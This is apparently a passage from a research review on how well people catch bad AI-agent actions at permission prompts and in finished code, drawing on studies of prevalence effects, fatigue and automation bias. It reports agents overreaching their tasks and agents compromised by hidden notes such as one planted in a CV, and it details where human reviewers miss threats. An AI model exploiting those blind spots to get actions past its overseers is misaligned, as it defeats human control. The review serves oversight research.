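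A fault in that list could still send out real money, so the invented order should belong to a test account with no bank card attached. Any payment that got past the list would then fail. Before the trial, the shop should approve a few seeded refunds itself to check both safeguards. It also has to keep test decisions out of its stock counts, its emails to customers and any records the agent later reads. The same method works for a command that deletes files. The program logs the reviewer's approval and never passes the command to a computer that could run it.

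Evans and colleagues did all this by hand in a large hospital. Over nine months they slipped 100 cases, half of them with cancer, into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists, who saw about eight each. They gave every case an invented name, date of birth and identity number, and kept the radiologists' readings out of the official records. If a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report, the researchers revealed that the case was a test, so that staff wouldn't try to call back a patient who didn't exist.

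All 14 radiologists had agreed in writing to take part, and none reported recognising an inserted case. A company can therefore tell reviewers that it will sometimes test them, and get their consent, without necessarily spoiling the test. This is also fairer to them. The company should not reveal when the tests will come or what they will look like.

Airports routinely use seeding. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger describe how the machine then shows a message when the screener spots the projected threat, misses it, or raises an alarm over a bag without one. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who detect too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they go back to work.

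However, the fake threats can look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 such images from an airport where screeners found 88% of projected threats. Of these images, 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The share was 65% when the software had projected the threat onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it had projected it onto a bag. The raters had just spent an hour learning about these flaws, so they probably noticed more than they would at work. Even so, if screeners recognise some of the fakes, their hit rate will overstate how well they find real threats.

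The refund shop could make the same mistake by inventing customers with no past orders, whom a reviewer would soon learn to spot. Copying the order histories of ordinary accounts and changing the names would work better. Before the test, the shop could also mix some seeded refunds with real ones and ask a few colleagues to pick out the fakes. If they do no better than chance, the seeded refunds are realistic enough.

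The queue is already full of good refunds, so the shop only needs to seed bad ones. An auditor can check the refunds that the reviewer rejected and count the good ones. Since nearly all refunds in the queue are good, dividing that count by the total number of refunds in the queue gives a close estimate of the false rejection rate, even if nobody knows exactly how many bad refunds the reviewer approved.

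A reviewer who rejects a seeded refund should be told promptly that it was a test, before writing to an invented customer. If the shop is training its reviewers, it should also tell them about misses at once, as airports do. It should wait until the end of the trial if it is measuring them, because feedback can change how people decide.

### Why people miss rare errors more often

The radiologists in the hospital study missed 30% of the inserted cancers during ordinary work, where about 1% of cases had cancer even with the test cases included. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect.

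The 15 cancers that radiologists missed in ordinary work were detectable. All six laboratory readers found seven of them, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader. False alarms were also less common in ordinary work, at 20% against 27%, although that difference could be due to chance. The miss and false-alarm rates put the criterion, c, at about 0.16 in ordinary work and −0.28 in the laboratory. The higher value in ordinary work means that the radiologists wanted more evidence before reporting a cancer when cancers were rare.

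Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since the laboratory readers also knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that readers should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which would have narrowed the gap. That is reasonable, but people may also concentrate harder when they know someone is checking their answers.

Experiments that change only the prevalence give firmer evidence. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which 40% to 60% of images had a target with searches in which 1% to 30% did. When targets were rare, people were much more likely to answer "absent", and c shifted by about 1.8 standard deviations, but there was no reliable effect on d'. The shift was not reliably smaller for professionals than for novices. The true shift may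 be less than 1.8, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign that weak results went unpublished.

A shift like this could lead the refund shop to overestimate its reviewer's catch rate. If the reviewer used a threshold of zero in a laboratory test where half the refunds were bad, but the usual 0.56 at work, the catch rate would be 86% in the test and 70% at work.

The rarity of each kind of error also matters. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a phone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Part of this gap may be because some of the rare items were less familiar.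 Still, a shop that seeds only duplicate refunds will learn little about how well its reviewers catch a rare kind of fraud.

Seeding can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners checked five sets of bags. Threats were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners detected threats better in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where threats were rare again.

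Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found a similar effect when they added known targets to a search for rare letters. In one experiment, students looked for a T or an O, and 80% of the added targets were the same letter. The added targets mostly helped students find that letter. The share they found rose from 70.5% without added targets to 78.9% with them. For the other letter, it rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be chance.

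Seeded errors in a live test should therefore be few, spread out and varied. If the refund shop adds five a week, the base rate rises from 2% to about 2.5%, which reviewers are unlikely to notice. If it adds 100 a week to finish quickly, the rate rises to about 11%, and the shop will be measuring reviewers in conditions they never normally face.

### How far this carries over to agent review

None of these experiments involved an agent's proposals, and looking for a shape in an image isn't the same as judging whether a refund follows a policy. But the two tasks have some things in common. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in view until the expert moves on, unlike the brief signals in older studies of attention. A permission prompt usually stays on the screen too, so reviewers who miss a bad action often had time to look.

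Habit probably carries over too. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* explains that part of the prevalence effect can come from people getting used to pressing the "absent" button and answering too fast. A reviewer who clicks "approve" more than 900 times a week could easily do the same. Boredom is another likely cause. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for rare and common targets and attributed most misses to wandering attention. Reviewing a queue of similar refunds is hardly more interesting than the letter search in that study.

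The main reason for doubt is that refund reviewers seldom hear about their mistakes. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, the shift toward "absent" was larger when people learned after every search whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues also describe studies in which people sorted items into categories without feedback and, when one category became rare, widened it to include borderline cases. A refund reviewer also sorts proposals into good and bad, so the reviewer might become stricter when bad proposals are rare, the opposite of what happened to the radiologists.

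A catch rate measured when half the proposals are bad may therefore be wrong for ordinary work, probably by being too high. Only a test at a realistic base rate can show by how much, so it would be a mistake to subtract 18 percentage points from a laboratory catch rate because radiologists lost that many.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose the refund shop wants to show that a reviewer catches at least 90% of bad refunds. If the true catch rate were exactly 90%, the chance of catching 29 seeded errors in a row would be 0.9^29, or 4.7%. So a reviewer who catches all 29 has shown a catch rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. The confidence bound is one-sided because the shop only cares whether the rate might be lower.

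Allowing one miss raises the number of seeded errors needed to 46, and allowing two raises it to 61. The shop must choose its number in advance. If it plans for 29 but extends the test to 46 after one miss, a reviewer whose true catch rate is exactly 90% has about a 7% chance of passing either at 29 or at 46, rather than the less than 5% the shop intended.

Good reviewers also often fail short tests. Someone who catches 95% of bad refunds has a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. Failing the test doesn't show that a reviewer catches fewer than 90%, so the shop shouldn't discipline anyone for a single miss.

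Estimating a catch rate takes more seeded errors than checking it against a minimum. If reviewers catch 90 of 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 82% to 95%. At five seeded errors a week, the shop would need 20 weeks to reach 100. Estimating the rate as precisely for each kind of bad refund would take far longer, so the shop should probably concentrate on the kinds that would do the most harm.

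### Why repeated decisions count for less

All of this arithmetic assumes that each decision is independent of the others. If ten reviewers judge ten seeded errors each, the shop has 100 decisions, but a careless reviewer will tend to miss several and a careful one very few. The 100 decisions then hold less information about reviewers in general than 100 decisions by different people would. A standard formula estimates how much less:

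effective number of decisions = total decisions ÷ [1 + (decisions per reviewer − 1) × ρ]

Here ρ (rho) measures how alike one reviewer's decisions are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than decisions by different people, and 1 if each reviewer either catches everything or misses everything. If ρ were 0.2, the 100 decisions would give about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval around a 90% catch rate would widen to roughly 76–96%. If a single reviewer made all 100 decisions, the shop would learn a lot about that person but almost nothing about the others.

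Reusing the same proposal causes the same problem. If 100 people each judge the same bad refund, the result mostly shows how hard that refund is to spot. Anthropic showed 1,053 people one dangerous command each, which avoided repeated decisions by the same person. How far the result applies to other commands still depends on how varied the tested commands were.

The shop should therefore break its results down by reviewer and by proposal. Suppose ten reviewers judge the same ten seeded refunds and make 70 of the 100 possible catches. If each reviewer catches about seven, but not the same seven, they are probably losing concentration at random moments. If all ten catch the same seven refunds and miss the same three, the cause is more likely in those three refunds or on the screen, and replacing the reviewers wouldn't help. A statistical model that allows for differences among both people and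 proposals, like the one in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, can then give an overall catch rate with a realistic margin of error. Evans and colleagues used a simpler test that treats every reading as independent, although the same six people produced all the laboratory readings. Their evidence for a difference is therefore somewhat weaker than reported.

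## How often do people catch bad actions at permission prompts?

In three studies from 2026, people rejected 14%, 60% and 66% of bad actions at permission prompts. At the lowest rate, the refund shop's reviewer would stop about 3 of the week's 20 bad refunds, and at the highest about 13. The studies differ in too many ways for these figures to count as estimates of the same quantity.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

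The lowest figure comes from the trial that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it made auto mode, its automatic reviewer, the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts, and they worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one ordinary prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

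The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers rejected only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
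| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode allowed 116 of the commands, and the testers rejected only 6 of those, so 110 got past both. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have rejected about 16. The commands that auto mode missed were therefore probably harder for people too. Adding these testers as a second check would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to just 89.6%. Someone who saw only a few doubtful commands a day might do better, but this trial didn't test that.

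With over a thousand testers, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is narrow, from about 12% to 16%. The trial's design is a bigger concern than chance. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the trial to justify a change to it. It has not published the commands, and "clearly dangerous" is its own description. Auto mode is built to block commands that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so a test made up of such commands could inflate its 89% catch rate. This is less of a problem for the testers' 13.6%, because obviously dangerous commands should be easy for people to catch too.

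The artificial environment could have lowered the testers' score. Deleting files on a study computer harms nobody, and a tester who wants to finish a coding task has little reason to stop. Some testers may have understood the command and approved it because they assumed the computer was disposable, which would be reasonable in the study but harmful at work. The results don't separate these testers from people who never read the prompt. It is also unclear how many testers could recognise a dangerous command. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its article but paid developers in its chart caption.

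The problem seems to occur in ordinary use as well as in the laboratory. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, and many have arranged to see fewer of them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking. Some of these rules allow any Python program to run, which in practice allows almost anything. At some point, 62% of users had switched off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. These figures don't measure how many bad commands got through, but people who read prompts carefully and found them useful would probably not do so much to avoid them.

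Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This makes sense only if they review those changes much more carefully than the testers reviewed their prompts. Users rejected 39% of plans, but this is only weak evidence of such care, because they rejected some plans for reasons other than catching a bad action.

### A game in which a third of the commands are threats

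People who know that threats are coming catch far more of them. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (2026) reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. Some commands are routine, such as running a project's tests, and others are threats, such as sending the user's passwords to a stranger. Across 409,000 decisions in more than 40,000 runs, about 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed one threat in three.

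| Type of threat | Example | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | Deleting every file on the computer | 11.7% |
| Lasting change to the system | Adding a hidden scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | Contacting an unfamiliar server | 33.4% |
| Reading beyond the task | Opening a file of cloud passwords | 35.0% |

Players seem to have judged commands more by how alarming they looked than by how much harm they could do. They were three times as likely to miss a command that read passwords as one that was obviously destructive, even though a stolen cloud password can cost a company as much as a wiped disk.

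The threat that players missed most often was `npm run analyze`, which they approved 64.7% of the time. This command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze". In the game, the script also sent data to an outside server, and the agent's log showed the script just above the prompt. Players missed the three threats of this kind 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for other attacks that sent data out or ran unknown code. Apparently, many players read only the command.

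The same weakness appears outside games. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents handle files, reviewed 290 incident reports. Prompts that didn't make a command's effect clear contributed to 31 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. A command such as `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows anything in the script. The refund reviewer has the same problem with the duplicate kettle refund.

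Players also blocked plenty of harmless commands. They refused 59% of requests to use the company's internal server for software packages, 45% of requests to clear out old build files, and 43% of requests to stop a program that was occupying a network port. These examples show that some of the caution was indiscriminate, but they don't give an overall false rejection rate, because scalex.dev chose them for being blocked so often. Although 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than one in five safe commands. Luck also helped, because a run had only three or four threats on average, and someone who catches two-thirds of threats would have a perfect run between 20% and 30% of the time.

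The game's author acknowledges that it was short, that players were in a hurry, and that threats were far more common than at work. Players also chose to take part, many of them probably after reading about it on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. People can play more than once, so there may have been fewer than 40,000 players behind the 40,000 runs. The comparison between types of command is more trustworthy than the overall catch rate, because all the commands appeared under the same conditions.

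### An assistant that does more than it should

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* is the only one of the three studies that reports both how many bad actions people blocked and how many good ones they let through. Its 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. Those 7 included buying $12 travel insurance, reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was going away.

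One group approved or denied every action. For another, an automatic reviewer allowed 8 of the required actions and sent the other 10 actions to the participant. The last group wrote four rules in advance, covering spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. For each rule, they could let the assistant act, make it ask first or forbid the action.

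| Group | Participants | Overreach blocked | Required actions completed | Prompts per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 59.6% | 94.1% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Automatic screening | 44 | 53.9% | 96.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 39.6% | Similarly high | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People asked to approve each action spent about eight seconds on it. They blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and wrongly refused 5.9% of the required ones. They could tell the two kinds apart reasonably well (pooled d' of about 1.8) but leaned towards approval (criterion c of about 0.66).

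The catch rate also depends on which actions count as bad. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. This counted as overreach, although many people would welcome such a call. Without that action, the group's catch rate rises to 68%.

Automatic screening nearly halved the number of prompts but blocked none of the seven overreaching actions. It sent them all to the participants, who approved 46% of them. The first group approved 40%, and a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

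People who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment for the mix and order of actions, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The result was similar when participants who joined late were excluded. The 14.5-point gap between rules and automatic screening was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Writing rules also did not reliably save time, because setting them up took about half a minute of a two-minute session.

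The rules failed mainly because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the overreach came back to them as prompts, and they approved 67% of it. At most part of that leniency could be due to who saw the prompts, since the strictest people had forbidden some categories outright and were never asked about them. Even counting everything the rules blocked, 60% of overreach went ahead in this group, against 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the study can't test this.

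Participants also approved actions they had earlier said they didn't want. Before the session, they judged eight similar situations. When the assistant later asked to do something that matched a situation they had marked "never", they approved it 24 times out of 56. They still reported feeling in control, as did people in the other groups.

Each group was small, and participants supervised only one scripted day, with no real money or messages at stake.

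### Why the catch rates are so far apart

| | Anthropic's trial | Browser game | Permission study, every action approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 13.6% | About 66% | 59.6% |
| Share of bad actions | One per session | About 34% | 39% |
| Main task | Coding | Approving commands | Supervising an assistant |
| What people knew | Someone was evaluating them | Some commands were threats | They should decide as if supervising a new assistant |
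| Form of the request | Commands | Commands and a log | Plain descriptions |
| Cost of a wrong approval | None | Lost points and time | None |
| Good actions rejected | Not reported | No overall figure | 5.9% |

Severity can't be the main reason. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of commands that were supposed to be clearly dangerous, while people with no software background stopped a $12 insurance purchase about two-thirds of the time. In the game, players caught the most destructive commands most often, but those were also the easiest to recognise, so the effect of severity can't be separated from that of appearance.

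Warnings probably help people notice when an agent has been compromised. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people work with AI agents they had secretly compromised, for example by hiding a note in a CV that changed which applicant the agent preferred. The researchers then asked participants whether anything had seemed odd. People who saw only a notice at the start reported a problem in 8.6% of cases. The rate was 20% for people who saw a reminder beside every answer and 25% for those interrupted by an alert when the agent's output looked suspicious.

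Li and colleagues assigned the warnings at random, so the warnings probably caused at least some of the improvement. The exact rates are less certain, because the paper gives the group sizes as roughly 100 each in one place and as 183, 60 and 60 in another. Noticing something odd is also different from rejecting a command. Still, three-quarters of the attacks went unnoticed even with the strongest warning, so warnings alone probably don't explain the gap between 14% and 66%.

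The share of bad actions may also explain the low catch rate in Anthropic's trial, because people adopt a higher threshold for rejecting when targets are rare. If that were the only cause, the testers would have had about the same d' as the people in the permission study, 1.8, and would have rejected only about 1 in 500 ordinary commands. If they rejected 3%, as Claude Code's users do, their d' was only about 0.8. In that case many of them either weren't reading or couldn't tell what the command would do, and a lower threshold would mostly have produced more wrong rejections. Anthropic could narrow this down a great deal by publishing how often the testers rejected ordinary commands.

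Even with that number, the three studies couldn't show whether people do badly because bad actions are rare or because they are busy with other work. In both studies with high catch rates, bad actions were common and approving was the participants' whole job, while in Anthropic's trial the bad action was rare and the prompts interrupted other work. The permission study's screening results hint slightly that frequent bad actions aren't enough by themselves for people to catch them. Seven of the ten prompts the screening group saw were overreach, and the group still approved nearly half of the overreach.

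Expertise doesn't explain the pattern in any simple way. The people without software backgrounds did much better than the paid testers, but their prompts were also easier to read, such as "Read your recent bank transactions". In the experiment by Li and colleagues, participants with advanced technical expertise noticed slightly fewer attacks than others under all three kinds of warning. The differences were small, so expertise didn't seem to make people worse at noticing attacks, but it clearly didn't help them.

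Real stakes might make people more careful, and none of these studies had any. The best evidence from working developers is not encouraging. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, which was not a reliable difference.

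The 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than the other developers did, for six of the seven types of action. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were also more likely to approve without looking closely (70% against 43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. These results don't show that high stakes cause carelessness. The survey relies on self-reports, and it can't show how many bad actions people approved. But it doesn't support the idea that people will read prompts properly when the work is serious.

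### Does attention fade during a session?

In Anthropic's trial, people who met the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time. Those who had already answered 50 or more prompts blocked it about 5% of the time. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people and don't establish that individual testers got tired. Someone who clicks through prompts quickly will reach the fiftieth sooner, and may have been careless from the start. Unless the dangerous command arrived at a randomly chosen point and testers couldn't affect how many prompts they saw, some of the fall could be due to differences between the people tested early and those tested late.

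A decline would fit older research on vigilance, though, which is the ability to stay watchful for rare signals over a long period. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this work, traces the start of laboratory research to Norman Mackworth in 1948. He found that people watching or listening for occasional targets detected fewer of them after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

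Researchers have long argued about whether people become worse at spotting targets (a lower d') or more reluctant to report them (a higher c). People may also stop looking for a while, which reduces both correct detections and false alarms. Klein and Feltmate point out that this is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two.

Without the false rejection rate, the trial's fall from 17% to 5% fits two explanations. Suppose testers rejected 3% of ordinary commands early in a session, which would put their d' at about 0.93. If they still rejected 3% after 50 prompts, their d' had dropped to about 0.24, and they could hardly tell dangerous commands from ordinary ones. But if they now rejected only 0.5% of ordinary commands, their d' hadn't changed, and they had just become more willing to approve.

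The browser game is only weak evidence of fatigue. Players improved over the first few commands and then missed more threats towards the end, however many commands they answered. But time was running out by then, and they may have rushed to answer a few more. The game also involved only about ten decisions, which is too few to test endurance well.

There are also signs of a slower change, over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%. Approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

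Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, meaning that people respond less to something they have seen many times. They concede that the agents' code may have improved, since the companies updated their agents during the study. In that case, it would make sense for reviewers to approve more and comment less. The study did not directly measure code quality, so it shows that reviewers' behaviour changed, but not that they missed more errors.

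### When the machine has usually been right

Automation bias can lead people to approve bad actions even when they aren't tired, such as on the first prompt of the day. When an agent asks to run a command, people can take the request itself as a sign that the command is a good idea.

The clearest experiments come from medicine. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants prescribed medicines with software that was supposed to warn them of errors. Prescribing errors fell by 58.8% when the software was right and rose by 86.6% when it was wrong. When the software failed to give a warning, participants missed 28.7% more errors than those who had no such software. They had apparently taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the prescription was safe. A reviewer of an AI agent's proposed actions could easily make the same mistake when an automatic screen has not flagged a proposal.

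Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

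*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this research to the approval of agents' actions, and argues that long use of agents wears down the skills that oversight depends on. The paper draws on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the system needs help. It is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation, so the long-term effect on people who approve agents' actions is still largely a prediction.

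The automation bias experiments give a more immediate reason for concern about the refund shop. In the mammogram experiment, participants saw ten correct suggestions in a row before the first wrong one. The refund agent makes 49 good proposals for every bad one, and its reviewer has to stay skeptical all week.

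## Do people find errors in an agent's work as it runs or once it is finished?

A permission prompt covers one action. Someone who watches an agent run, or checks its finished work, can see more but has more to check. In the most detailed experiment so far on finished work, programmers fixed 28 of 71 hidden errors in an agent's code, or 39%. In another experiment, people avoided more website traps when they supervised an agent than when they worked alone, probably in part because the agent avoided most of the traps on its own.

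### Code that passed its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 Python programmers each complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In each task, the agent wrote one function, such as one that totals a member's charges, directly into the file. The programmer could read the code, edit it, run it on examples or question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before the programmer could submit it, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

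The researchers controlled what the agent wrote. Each participant had six tasks. Two had correct code, two had a silent defect, where the code broke a requirement but passed the checks, and two had a visible failure, where the code failed the checks and a comment pointed to the problem. Participants did one task of each kind in each of two rounds, in an order that varied between participants. After the first round, they saw how their three solutions had done.

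The programmers resolved 10 of 36 (28%) silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. One other case had no usable result. Success rates varied far more between tasks than between rounds.

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
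| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first-listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Attendance | Drops members from their second and later classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

The overall figure of 39% could easily have been 20% or 60% with a different set of defects. Programmers' confidence was almost no guide to whether they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they failed to resolve a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

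Programmers averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of that difference must be time spent repairing the code. Slower tasks also didn't always have higher success rates, since billing had the highest success rate and the shortest average time.

Programming skill seemed to help people resolve silent defects. Self-described beginners resolved 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

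A larger experiment supports the findings on confidence and time but not the one on skill. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 programmers to judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that test whether a function's result is right. The programmers caught 49% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 26% of the correct ones, which gives a pooled d' of only about 0.6. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

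People who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted it. Participants didn't have to repair anything, so this is better evidence that catching errors takes longer. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that programming experience improved accuracy. Skill may matter more when people have to design their own tests and fix the code, as they did in the 36-person study.

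### Where checking broke down

The billing task shows why checking often fails. The function should add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version ignored refunds as well. Suppose a programmer tries three tests, with amounts invented here for illustration:

| Test | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
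| An approved charge of $50 and a cancelled charge of $20 | $50 | $50 |
| An approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

The first test is too general to reveal anything. The second is better because it tests a real risk in the requirements, but it's the wrong risk. Only the third exposes the defect, and the programmer still has to notice that $50 is wrong, correct the code and test it again. A programmer could also find the defect by reading the code.

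Dissanayake and colleagues traced all 71 silent-defect cases through these steps. The 43 failures happened at different points:

- In 6 cases, the programmer relied on the required checks alone.
- In 23, the programmer did something more, but only in a general way, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code.
- In 5, the programmer tested a specific risk that had nothing to do with the defect.
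- In 5, a test exposed the defect but the programmer didn't realise it.
- In 4, the programmer recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it.

About two-thirds of the failures therefore happened before the programmer had tested any specific requirement. The last four cases also show that resolving a defect is a stricter standard than rejecting a bad proposal. The catch rate is about 45% if it includes everyone who recognised the defect, whether or not they fixed it.

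The share of programmers who recognised the defect rose from 31% in the first round to 54% in the second. They went beyond the required checks about as often in both rounds (about 92% of cases, then 91%), so the improvement came from better checks. Many had learned from their first-round results that code could pass and still be wrong, and one participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Practice may have helped too. Reviewers who never learn about the errors they missed would improve less, so the first-round figure may be the better guide to ordinary work.

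Even that figure could be too high, because two-thirds of the tasks began with faulty code and people usually miss more errors when errors are rare. It could also be too low, since some participants said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been real. The study doesn't report how often people wrongly "corrected" sound code, so its results don't show whether participants were skilled at spotting defects or just generally suspicious.

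### Three kinds of oversight

Dissanayake and colleagues use these results to distinguish three kinds of oversight that companies often treat as one. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked, which the study measured by asking them to rate their confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what they observably do, such as reading code, running tests or returning to the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

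The three kinds can give different results for the same task. A programmer who reran the billing example four times and felt sure of the result would score well on the first two and fail on the third. In the study, people did some extra checking in 92% of silent-defect cases but resolved only 39%.

Ratings of thoroughness were more useful than ratings of confidence, but only for comparing one person's ratings with each other. Sixteen programmers resolved one of their silent defects and missed the other. On average, they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the defect they resolved. But people who generally rated themselves highly didn't spend more time or run more tests than others. A manager could therefore use a rating that is unusually low for a particular reviewer, but not a comparison of two reviewers' averages.

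Measuring how much programmers type can also be misleading. They spent 62% of the time not typing in tasks where they resolved the defect, compared with 43% in tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking during that time. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably predicted who would find a defect.

### After a visible failure

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

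These figures are limited evidence because the first comes from twelve people and the second from just six. The tasks also differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for that. The study's overall totals imply one more success among these 35 cases than the two figures do, and in a group of 11 one case changes the rate by about nine percentage points. Overall, programmers did about as well on silent defects that came after a visible failure in the same round (40%) as on those that came before one (39%). It is plausible that one good result can undo the caution caused by a bad one, but this needs a larger test.

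### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

These programmers mostly judged code that the agent had already written. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people who watched an agent work. Dark patterns are designs that push people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box that shares their data. The researchers built imitation shopping, social media and video websites for 16 tasks, each with one dark pattern.

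The 22 participants did eight tasks themselves and supervised eight done by Operator, a web agent from OpenAI. Nobody told them the study was about manipulation. When supervising, they watched a recording that showed the agent's plan in one panel and its actions in another. Letting the recording play counted as approval, and skipping it as disagreement.

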